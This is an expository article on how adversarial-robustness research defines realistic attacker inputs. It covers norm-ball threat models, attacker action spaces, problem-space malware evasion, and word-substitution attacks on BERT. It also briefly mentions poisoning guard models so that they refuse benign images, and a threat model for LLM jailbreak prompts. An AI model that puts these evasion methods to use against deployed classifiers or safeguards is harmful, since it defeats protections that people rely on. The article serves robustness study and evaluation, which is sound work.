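# Defining the set of realistic inputs in adversarial example research

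## What a robustness claim has to specify

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have since built many models meant to withstand such attacks. They usually summarize each model's performance in a single figure, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack.

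A model's robust accuracy depends on two choices made before any experiment. The first is the input set, meaning the inputs that the attacker may submit and that the model must get right. The second is the correct answer for each of those inputs. If the input set holds only the unmodified test images, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary test accuracy. If it holds every image that a computer can store, no existing model does well. Published claims use input sets between these extremes, and readers can't judge a claim without knowing which set it uses.

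### Images as lists of numbers

A model receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these to between 0 and 1. An image x is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier is a function f that assigns one of the ten labels to every point in that space. An ordinary classifier has no label for "none of these", so it labels even television static as one of the ten classes.

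Almost all possible combinations of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image look like coloured noise, because neighbouring pixels mostly resemble each other in a photograph but not in a random draw. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated the dimension of the photographs in each CIFAR-10 class, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which those photographs vary. They also estimated the dimension of the inputs that a standard network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence, which they collected by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network reached that confidence. One measure gave about 10 dimensions for the photographs and about 3,060 for the network's inputs. Another gave about 20 for the photographs and at least 500 for the network's inputs. Some of the images that the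 network confidently labels "cat" look like plain noise to a person.

Test accuracy measures a model's performance only in the small region of input space where photographs lie. Models work well on only a very small part of the inputs they might encounter, according to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), and an attacker has no reason to stay within that part.

### The discovery of 2013 and the word "small"

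Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), one of two groups that found the problem independently, described it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the shortest perturbation r (the difference between the submitted image and the original) that made the network's output f(x + r) equal l, with all pixel values still between 0 and 1. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. They found such perturbations for every network and every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that a viewer could hardly see.

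On handwritten digits, a perturbation with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. The direction of the change did the damage, and random noise of the same size would have had little effect. Even when random noise was more than fifteen times as strong and made the digits hard for a person to read, the classifier still got about half of them right.

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues approached the subject from computer security. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting how often certain keywords occur. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so they let the attacker only raise the counts. Five to ten additions were enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector almost every time.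 They also capped the distance between the original and the altered file, but the cap represented the attacker's effort rather than what a human could see.

The first adversarial images were surprising because the changes to them were so small, and smallness soon became part of what the term meant. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) called their perturbed images "adversarial examples", and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples in general as the product of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) trace the field's preoccupation with small changes to the 2013 result. They cite some seventy papers that treat resistance to restricted perturbations as a gain in security, and they doubt that most of these papers describe anything a real attacker would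 do.

### Two definitions

The 2017 OpenAI post, which Goodfellow co-wrote, defines adversarial examples more broadly, as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a ...". This definition requires neither an original image nor a small change. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, prefers it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), but grants that the field has no agreed definition. Goodfellow's own example is a phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material". Nobody had perturbed the picture, but it counts under this definition because Goodfellow had looked for a setting that would fool the model. The EU AI Act uses similar wording, and its text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model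 to make a mistake".

To write the definition down one needs a symbol for the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use a labelling oracle O, an assumed source of correct labels for any input, in practice a group of people. O returns one of the classes, or the symbol ⊥ for an input that has no valid label. An adversarial example that succeeds is then any input x′, made for the purpose, with

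f(x′) ≠ O(x′).

An ordinary classifier can never return ⊥, so if the formula covers noise images, for which the oracle returns ⊥, every such classifier is wrong on nearly the whole space. Tramèr and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model to match the oracle only where the oracle assigns a class. A study of face recognition for door locks might well include noise images, since opening the door to a noise pattern is plainly a mistake.

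The practical trouble with the broad definition is that O consists of people. An attack program works through a long series of candidate images for each test image, and nobody can put every candidate to a panel. So most researchers use a relaxation. They start from a test image x that has the label y and that the model classifies correctly, and they count x′ as an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

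The double bars stand for a norm, which measures a perturbation's size as a single number, and ε is the largest size allowed. All the inputs within that limit form the norm ball around x. A computer can check both conditions quickly.

The formula no longer includes the oracle. The altered image gets the original's label, as though what Goodfellow and colleagues call a "heuristic labeler" had copied it from a nearby point. The relaxation therefore assumes that O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in the ball, and the usual procedure never tests this. Szegedy and colleagues state as fact that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category", while Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, say openly that they are assuming it.

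The assumption that a change leaves the correct label intact is safe for very small ε. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) began their argument with changes smaller than the precision of an ordinary image file, which saving the file would erase. But the same paper uses ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits, a quarter of the way from black to white, and justifies this in a footnote on the grounds that people can still read such digits. Unlike the argument from file precision, this is a claim about human readers, and it needs evidence. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets each pixel value change by up to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images attacked at that limit and estimated that about one in ten no longer fitted its original label. The study was small, but it used the field's most popular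 benchmark at its standard setting.

### Measuring, training and proving

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model stays correct against every attack tried within the input set. Ideally it would cover every point in the set, but researchers can't search a whole norm ball in 3,072 dimensions, so they run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might cause errors on some of those images, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the ideal one. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by the result. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model there gets 93.6% of unmodified images right and 75.28% under attack, at the limit of 8/255. The undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues examined scored 94.78% on unmodified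 images and 0% under attack.

Adversarial training, the most common defence, means training a model on attacked inputs, generated afresh as it learns. Bartoldson and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, S for the permitted perturbations and L for a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part looks for the most damaging perturbation of each training image, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. The method helps a good deal. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier's error rate under a simple attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the label in the formula is y, the label of the original. If some image in the ball really has become something else, training teaches the model to ignore the change.

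Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that a model's answer does not change anywhere in a given norm ball. It guarantees that no attack within the ball can change the answer, but not that the original label remains correct. Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a certificate covering 87% of test images, for changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel. They altered digits within that limit and asked people to read them. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the digits altered by a program and 12% of those the researchers altered by hand, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, because the model's answer had stayed the same while the digit turned into another one.

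### Sound and complete input sets

An input set is sound if every input in it is acceptable, and complete if it includes every acceptable input. Depending on what the study requires, an input is acceptable if it keeps the original's label or if it looks the same as the original.

Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when someone changes just 20 of its pixels. If a study lets the attacker submit any image that differs from the 3 in at most 20 pixels, and requires the model to keep answering "3", its set of allowed inputs is unsound because it contains a 5. A set can also be incomplete. The usual ball of radius 8/255 around a photograph of a truck excludes a copy with every pixel value raised by 20/255, even though everyone still sees the truck and a slightly longer exposure would brighten the picture in much the same way.

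An unsound set includes images whose correct label has changed, so the benchmark marks a model wrong for agreeing with people and right for missing the change. The one-in-ten estimate from CIFAR-10 implies that a person would score only about 90% on the benchmark. When a set is incomplete, the score may be accurate for the images in the set, but an attacker can use realistic images that it leaves out.

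Changing the radius ε fixes one kind of error but causes the other. Suppose that the nearest image of a different class is closer to x than a harmless variant of x is. A radius small enough to exclude the other class also excludes the variant, and a radius large enough to include the variant also includes the other class. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that when a norm ranks images this way, no choice of ε protects a model from both kinds of error.

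### The order of the decisions

A robustness claim must first specify the attacker's options. A threat model is the full statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and the input set is one part of it. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker chooses the starting image or receives it at random, which many papers leave out. These details determine which altered images count as acceptable. If someone will compare the altered image with the original, the two must look the same. If the attacker only needs viewers to recognise what is in the picture, large visible changes are acceptable as long as the content is preserved. In some attacks, no person ever looks at the input.

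A robustness claim must also specify the source of truth, because we can't judge whether a set is sound without knowing whose labels count. Some tasks have an objective answer that doesn't depend on human opinion, and Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime. For photographs, people are the usual authority, though Goodfellow regards them as only the best available approximation to the truth.

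The third decision is which formal set to use. A program must be able to test whether an input belongs to the set and search the set for damaging inputs. The norm ball is popular largely because both take little computation.

Finally, a robustness claim has to specify how researchers checked the set. They can show members of the set to the oracle and count how many have lost their original label, and they can look for acceptable inputs that the set leaves out. The members they show should include some picked by an attack, because random points in the ball may almost always be harmless, and an attacker doesn't pick at random.

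If researchers start with the third decision and choose a radius of 8/255 because earlier papers used it, they make the first two decisions by default. Their attacker is given a test image, can alter it only slightly, and can never change what it shows.

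## Working out what the attacker can submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers into five groups by the inputs they can submit, and call the inputs available to a group its action space.

### Five action spaces

The narrowest action space is the *indistinguishable perturbation*. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from ordinary data and may change it only in ways that a person comparing the two versions can't detect. The altered panda photograph of 2014 is an example. Gilmer and colleagues also allow a looser version, in which people notice the change some of the time.

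With a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker again starts from a given input but may alter it as heavily as they like, provided the content survives. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. Viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border as long as they can watch the fight, so the change needn't be subtle. Pirates already make such changes, sometimes by filming a television screen. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a particular person has the same action space, since the pictures must still clearly show that person.

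An attacker limited to *non-suspicious input* can build an input from scratch, as long as a person would take it for a real one. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people banned from an area. Cameras compare every face with a list, and guards who don't know the banned faces watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that leaves a believable and mostly uncovered face. They also describe an innocent-sounding advertisement that contains a command for a voice assistant. This example fits only if someone is in the room to become suspicious and the assistant doesn't confirm the command out loud, because otherwise the attacker has little reason to disguise the command.

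With *content-constrained input*, the attacker can submit anything that carries a required payload. A spam email has to deliver an advertisement, and spammers create images from scratch to do this. Malware has to run and do its damage, and often no person looks at it.

With *unconstrained input*, the attacker can submit anything. For example, a thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone can hold whatever they like up to the camera. The thief still has to make a mask or print a picture, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate limit, because it comes from the attacker's tools and would apply even if nobody were watching.

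### Who chooses the starting point

A spammer who writes a new advertisement has no original to alter, so a norm ball can't describe what they could send. Earlier research on spam distinguished spammers who want to get any message through a filter from those who need a particular message to arrive.

Even when the attacker has to start from an original input, it matters who picks it. The leading CIFAR-10 model withstands attack on about three-quarters of test images, so an attacker who is given a random image usually fails. An attacker who knows the model and can choose the image will pick one from the remaining quarter and succeed every time. Robust accuracy is an average over random starting images, so it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who can choose the image will succeed.

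Gilmer and colleagues go further and describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. The same CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images, so the attack would need about sixteen tries on average. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on unmodified images. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should presume such a defence makes a system less secure.

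Goodfellow, one of the five authors, takes a different view in a separate passage of the same paper, arguing that for security the number of errors often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and use them repeatedly. The choice between a defended and an undefended model then depends on how often attacks occur. One defended model would make fewer mistakes overall than the undefended model only if attacks of the expected kind occurred more than 7.1% of the time.

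The threat model should also include how many tries the attacker gets and who moves first. A social media site might ban an account the first time it uploads a forbidden picture, which leaves the attacker few chances to experiment. If attackers settle on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train on them, but a defender who goes first has to withstand whatever methods attackers choose later. Most defence papers seem to assume that the defender goes first, though some don't make this clear.

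### The stop sign and other threats

Nearly every defence paper that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed assumes that the attacker receives a random test input and may add any perturbation with a norm of at most ε. Of the five action spaces, indistinguishable perturbation is the closest to this assumption, though still a poor match. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes most pictures by a large amount in any of the usual norms.

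The best-known justification for these rules is an attack in which someone makes small changes to a stop sign, causing a self-driving car to misread it and drive into the junction. Gilmer and colleagues reply with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking a sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the makers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs however good their classifiers are.

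They find similar problems with the other usual examples. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a human would then review the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer as well. Someone who wants to pass a guarded checkpoint as another person has to convince the guard, so glasses that fool only the camera are not enough. In some papers on malware, the attacker can change only a few features of a randomly chosen malicious file, although real malware authors have no reason to limit themselves in this way.

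Gilmer and colleagues also tested a model for handwritten digits that Madry and colleagues had built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. Nobody had yet broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and altered only background pixels, by any amount, leaving the digits readable. This reduced the model's robust accuracy to 0%. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of its inner workings. Because altering the background preserves an image's content, the model had no protection against an attacker who only needs to preserve content.

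Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example. Attackers often gain from subtlety because it lets them deny the attack or keep it going longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can try a visible one or start from a different input.

### Cases proposed since 2018

The most direct reply came four months later in *AdVersarial*, where Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) call ad-blocking a "perfect example" of a threat that fits the usual rules. Some ad-blockers use a neural network to recognise advertisements by their appearance. The program runs on the user's computer, so an advertising company can download it and study the model. The company has a fixed starting point, because it has to display particular advertisements and can't keep drawing new ones until one gets through. It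 also doesn't want users to notice anything odd. Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual ad detectors, with a 100% success rate against each.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attack on guard models, which screen the images people send to AI services. The attacker alters harmless pictures so that a guard model flags them as unsafe, then spreads them online. When people later include one of these pictures in a request, the service refuses the request. The threat model requires the changes to be imperceptible, so that nobody detects the tampering and the pictures keep circulating. It enforces this with a small l-infinity limit, which caps how far any single pixel value may move.

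Both attackers have a real reason to be subtle, but neither strictly needs indistinguishability, because the people who see the advertisement or the shared picture don't have the original to compare it with. A faint texture that passes for part of the design would serve the advertising company as well as an invisible change would. The attacker who spreads pictures online can also choose which pictures to alter, so "non-suspicious input" describes that case better. Ad-blocking is the best example so far of an attacker who has to work from a given input and keep the changes discreet.

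Other later work mostly supports the critique. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) returns to the traffic sign and questions why the change should have to be imperceptible, since no person checks the inputs of a system running at scale. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Recurring problems include attacks that wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants, and attacks that academics carried out on real systems when it was unclear who else would have a reason to.

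Most research attacks rely on gradients, which show which small change to an input would do the most damage. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point to abundant evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics instead. For software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients. Gradient-based tests can still be useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that attackers may not compute gradients, but assumes that they could try random changes and keep the best ones, which is a slower version of the same search. A study can be realistic about how an attacker searches but unrealistic about which inputs the attacker can submit,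 or the reverse.

### Reasons that need no attacker

Gilmer and colleagues accept research on small perturbations but want researchers to give better reasons for it. The 2013 discovery, which had no security motive, was interesting because it showed how differently people and neural networks process images.

Small perturbations also make it easy to test a model on images outside its test set, because the altered image can keep the original's label. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the norm-ball test in 2014 as an easily evaluated toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions came from training more or less directly on the test's measure, and they didn't seem to work against other kinds of attack.

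Another reason is that an error found by an attack is still an error, and worth removing if possible. Gilmer et al. (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue from theory and experiment that errors on slightly perturbed images and errors on randomly corrupted ones have the same cause. If they are right, a defence that improves resistance to small perturbations should also improve accuracy on noisy photographs, so measuring that accuracy is an easy way to check any defence.

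The field's habits may also have a less flattering explanation. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the 2018 paper, suggests that researchers like small perturbations because they can be defined in one short equation and require no knowledge of the application.

### A set built from instrument noise

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) show how knowledge of the application can help define realistic inputs in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, a study from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The study involves no attacker. The engineers wanted to know whether the worst combination of ordinary disturbances could mislead a classifier, and they used the equipment's behaviour to work out which disturbances were plausible.

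Stray particles from the beam can damage CERN's Large Hadron Collider, so bent crystals steer them into an absorber. This only works when the crystal is at almost exactly the right angle. To find that angle, a motorised mount rotates the crystal while two monitors measure beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. At the right angle, losses usually drop near the crystal and peak sharply at the absorber. A neural network takes a sliding window of the two signals and classifies the crystal as steering particles fully ("channeling"), partly or not at all. A wrong classification could stop the search at a poor angle or make the operators repeat it.

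Fink and colleagues identified two sources of variation in the signals. The electronics add noise when they read out and digitise each measurement, and this noise is independent from one reading to the next. The beam itself also fluctuates, which affects both monitors at once. The permitted perturbation at time t on monitor c is therefore a sum of two parts:

δ(t, c) = a · u(t) + b · v(t, c).

Here u is the shared fluctuation and v is the separate noise. Both can take any value between −1 and 1. The limits a and b are 0.10 and 0.02 times the standard deviation of that monitor's signal. The researchers based them on the noise in normal recordings, as a cautious upper bound.

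Under this rule, no reading can move by more than 0.12 standard deviations. The two monitors share the larger part of the disturbance, so their movements can differ by at most 0.04. A norm ball with a radius of 0.12 puts the same limit on each reading, but it would let one monitor rise by 0.12 while the other falls by 0.12, a difference of 0.24. Most of the extra signals in the ball are ones that neither the beam nor the electronics would produce.

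The way the software prepares the data creates a second problem. Before the network receives a window, the software subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every signal has a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. It then adds zeros at the front until the window has 630 values. Standard attack tools perturb the network's input, which is the data after these steps.

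Fink and colleagues prove that every l-infinity ball around the prepared data contains impossible signals, however small the radius. For example, raising one prepared value by 0.1 in a window of 500 readings moves the mean from 0 to 0.1/500 = 0.0002. The software always produces a mean of exactly 0, so no recording could have led to this input. The same argument works for any change greater than zero. An attack can also alter the added zeros, which aren't measurements.

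Testing against the wrong set of inputs made the classifier look much less robust than it was. The network classified 93.9% of 296 undisturbed test windows correctly. When the researchers ran a standard attack on the prepared data with an ordinary l-infinity ball, robust accuracy was 9.5%. They then converted each successful attack back into a signal and discarded those that broke the limits or no longer fooled the full system, and robust accuracy rose to 76.7%. An attack designed for the correct set from the start gave 79.4%.

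Checking the attacks afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. In a run with a different tool, the researchers let the attack alter the added zeros, and the tool reported 71.6%. The check raised this figure to 91.9%, but the same tool found 83.8% when it searched the correct set. The attack had apparently focused on impossible signals and missed possible ones, so the checked figure made the classifier look safer than it was.

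The rule also has to hold over time. Successive windows overlap, so a disturbance must change a reading in the same way in every window that contains it. On one example scan, Fink and colleagues still found a disturbance that satisfied this condition and changed the answer from full to partial steering in a run of neighbouring windows. For single windows, adversarial training on the correct set raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2% and slightly improved accuracy on undisturbed windows.

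### Changing a program and changing its features

Malware detectors also work on prepared data. DREBIN, for example, turns an Android app into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a certain permission or contains a certain web address. An attack in *feature space* changes entries in this list, while an attack in *problem space* changes the app itself, which must still install and run.

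For photographs the distinction hardly matters, because an attacker can set each pixel value independently and save the result as a picture. With programs there is usually no way to work backwards from a changed list to an app that would produce it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, say that anyone who designs a problem-space attack should state four constraints:

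- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but never removing it.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the object still does what it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice researchers rely on a set of tests that both versions must pass.
- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This usually requires human judges.
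- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack survives routine cleaning, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the list to find weaknesses in earlier work. One attack added entries to the file where an app declares its permissions. The malware still worked, but a simple scan for unused permissions would have exposed the additions.

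The constraints also explain why attackers can't change features precisely. Suppose an attacker adds a function call to an app to change its features x by an amount δ. The call needs valid parameters and has to import other code, which adds further features. The modified app's features are then x + δ + η, where η stands for these *side-effect features*. They may help or hinder the attacker, who generally can't calculate them in advance.

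Two theorems connect problem space and feature space. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under constraints that every real object satisfies. The reverse holds if the attacker knows transformations that can change any feature by any amount, as with pixels. By the first theorem, a proof of robustness in feature space also covers real programs, provided the feature-space set includes everything the attacker could build. A small norm ball gives no such assurance, because a malware author doesn't care how many features change as long as the malware works and looks ordinary.

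To show that attackers still have many options under the constraints, Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that adds working pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones. In experiments with about 170,000 apps, it evaded both DREBIN and a version designed to be harder to evade. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

### Training on examples that could not exist

Realistic attacks are slow to run and laborious to design, so it would be convenient if a model trained on unrealistic examples, which are quicker and easier to produce, also withstood realistic ones. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on three tasks.

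For text classification, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms. The unrealistic attack changed single letters, for example turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". A spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of the letter changes but only 7.31% of TextFooler's sentences.

The second task was to detect traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Traffic data must obey certain rules. For instance, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, followed such rules in every example. The unrealistic attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input in the most damaging direction. It ignores the rules, and none of its examples satisfied them.

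For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, altered program files and ran them to check that they still worked. The table gives each model's accuracy against the realistic attack, according to which attacked examples it was trained on.

| Task and data | No attacked examples | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
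| Text: news topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on unrealistic examples gave full protection for botnet traffic, some for text and practically none for malware. Increasing the number of malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference.

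They explain the differences by comparing how the attacks move an input. In the botnet data, both attacks moved inputs in nearly the same direction and changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the directions differed much more. AIMED, which produced working malware, moved a file about 42 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file, while PGD moved it only 0.02 times that distance. Three tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the malware result is what one would expect from an input set that leaves out most of what the attacker can build.

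The malware experiment also included an attack that changed only features but followed the rules the researchers could write down. All of its examples passed the rule check, but training on them gave 75.75%, slightly worse than training without attacked examples. A feature list can satisfy every known rule and still not correspond to any working program.

Researchers keep using unrealistic examples because they are faster to generate. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per example, compared with about 45 seconds for AIMED. According to *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), most malware defences still work on features or ignore problem-space constraints, and adversarial training of this kind could even reduce robustness in real use.

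### Word substitutions and human readers

Text falls between photographs and programs because a computer can check spelling and some grammar by rule, but only a human reader can judge whether a sentence has kept its meaning. Readers can see any change to a word, so attacks on text classifiers usually replace a few words with similar ones and use automatic similarity measures to reject bad replacements.

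*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that often fooled BERT, then one of the leading language models. The paper reported that TextFooler's sentences kept their meaning, their grammar and the label that people gave them. According to *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), only two people took part in the original human evaluation, and most of the other attacks it reviewed had at most six judges, or none.

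Larger or stricter evaluations were less favourable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, found that attacks often changed a sentence's meaning and that 38% of the altered sentences contained new grammatical errors. When they raised the automatic similarity thresholds to match people's judgements of whether two sentences meant the same thing, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, combined human ratings of individual word swaps with a statistical analysis of four attack methods, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning.

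The 2023 study by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy was much larger, with 378 participants and nine attacks. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. They gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected that a computer had altered 21.43% of the original reviews and 60.33% of the altered ones.

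With two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, participants chose the expected label only 55.4% of the time, not much better than chance. With TextFooler, they chose it 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly worse than for the original reviews, but they thought a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's reviews. The 2022 hardening experiments treated TextFooler as realistic, which is fair if the attacker only needs the review to convey the same opinion of the film, but doubtful if the text also has to pass as human writing.

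This also helps reconcile the study with the 96% to 99% that Hauser and colleagues reported. A text's label is easier to preserve than its meaning, because a negative review can make a different complaint and still be negative. But a fake news story has to convey its particular falsehood and sound as if a person wrote it, so a study of fake news would need the stricter test.

Automatic limits were poor substitutes for human readers. The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether a review kept its label, although reviews with more altered words looked more suspicious. A cap on that number, the closest equivalent to ε in this field, would therefore not have preserved the labels. Grammar software found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, while participants who saw them next to the originals reported new errors in 40.6%. The survey covered only short English reviews and word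 replacement, so longer or more formal texts may give different results.

Some researchers define the permitted set of chatbot prompts by fluency. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) scores a prompt by how rare its short word sequences are in a large body of ordinary text, and admits only prompts that score below a threshold. A computer can check this with a table lookup, and the limit resembles the filters that some systems already use to reject garbled input. However, it tests only whether a prompt reads like ordinary text, not what the attacker is requesting.

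## Using human judgement as the ground truth

A malware researcher can run an altered program to see whether it still does damage, but most photographs allow no such test. A picture counts as a picture of a cat if people see a cat in it, and the labels in the standard image collections record what people perceived, without separate verification. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats human perception as a proxy for the oracle.

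The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if a human would put it in the same class as the original. The usual relaxation of this definition skips the human check, which requires someone to look at the altered image. A dataset's labels can't replace that check, because attacked images aren't in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people can agree on labels for many images that no dataset contains and that might never arise in nature.

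### Three questions to ask about an image

Researchers may show people an altered image to find out what it shows, whether it differs from the original, or whether it looks real. They often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

A well-known illusion shows that different tests of human judgement can give different answers about the same image. Only the eyes and mouth of a portrait are flipped, and then the whole picture is turned upside down. Everyone still sees a face, and most people who see only the edited version notice nothing odd, but someone who compares it closely with the unedited portrait, also upside down, can find the changes. When the edited picture is turned the right way up, the face looks grotesque, though it is still plainly a face. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) uses such faces to study what people accept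 as natural. It also cites evidence that people often miss inconsistent shadows and reflections, so a picture can look real even though no camera could have taken it.

Which question to ask depends on the attacker's action space, but the wording and set-up matter too. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether images had been perturbed. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, the original and copies with perturbation limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw examples of a strong and a weak perturbation, so they knew to look for signs of tampering. They judged one image at a time but could remember other versions of the same photograph. Their answers therefore don't show what an unsuspecting viewer would notice, or what someone would find by comparing the original and perturbed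 versions side by side.

### Can people be wrong about a picture?

Elsayed and colleagues object to defining adversarial examples by human opinion. They argue that an adversarial example causes a mistake, and that making a mistake is different from disagreeing with people. Otherwise, adversarial examples for people would be impossible, because people's answers would be right by definition. They reject imperceptibility as a requirement for a similar reason. If a change to an image alters how a person classifies it, the person has perceived something different.

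Henderson and colleagues reply that one can measure how unstable a person's perception is without deciding which answer is right. Their "adversarial gain" divides the change in a system's output by the change in its input:

gain = D_out(f(x), f(x′)) / D_in(x, x′),

where each D is a suitable measure of distance. A person whose answer swings after a tiny change has a high gain. But a high gain doesn't always mean a mistake. As Henderson and colleagues note, a small edit can push a borderline sentence from praise to criticism, and the answer ought to change with it. So the measure is useful for finding suspicious cases, but it can't replace the oracle.

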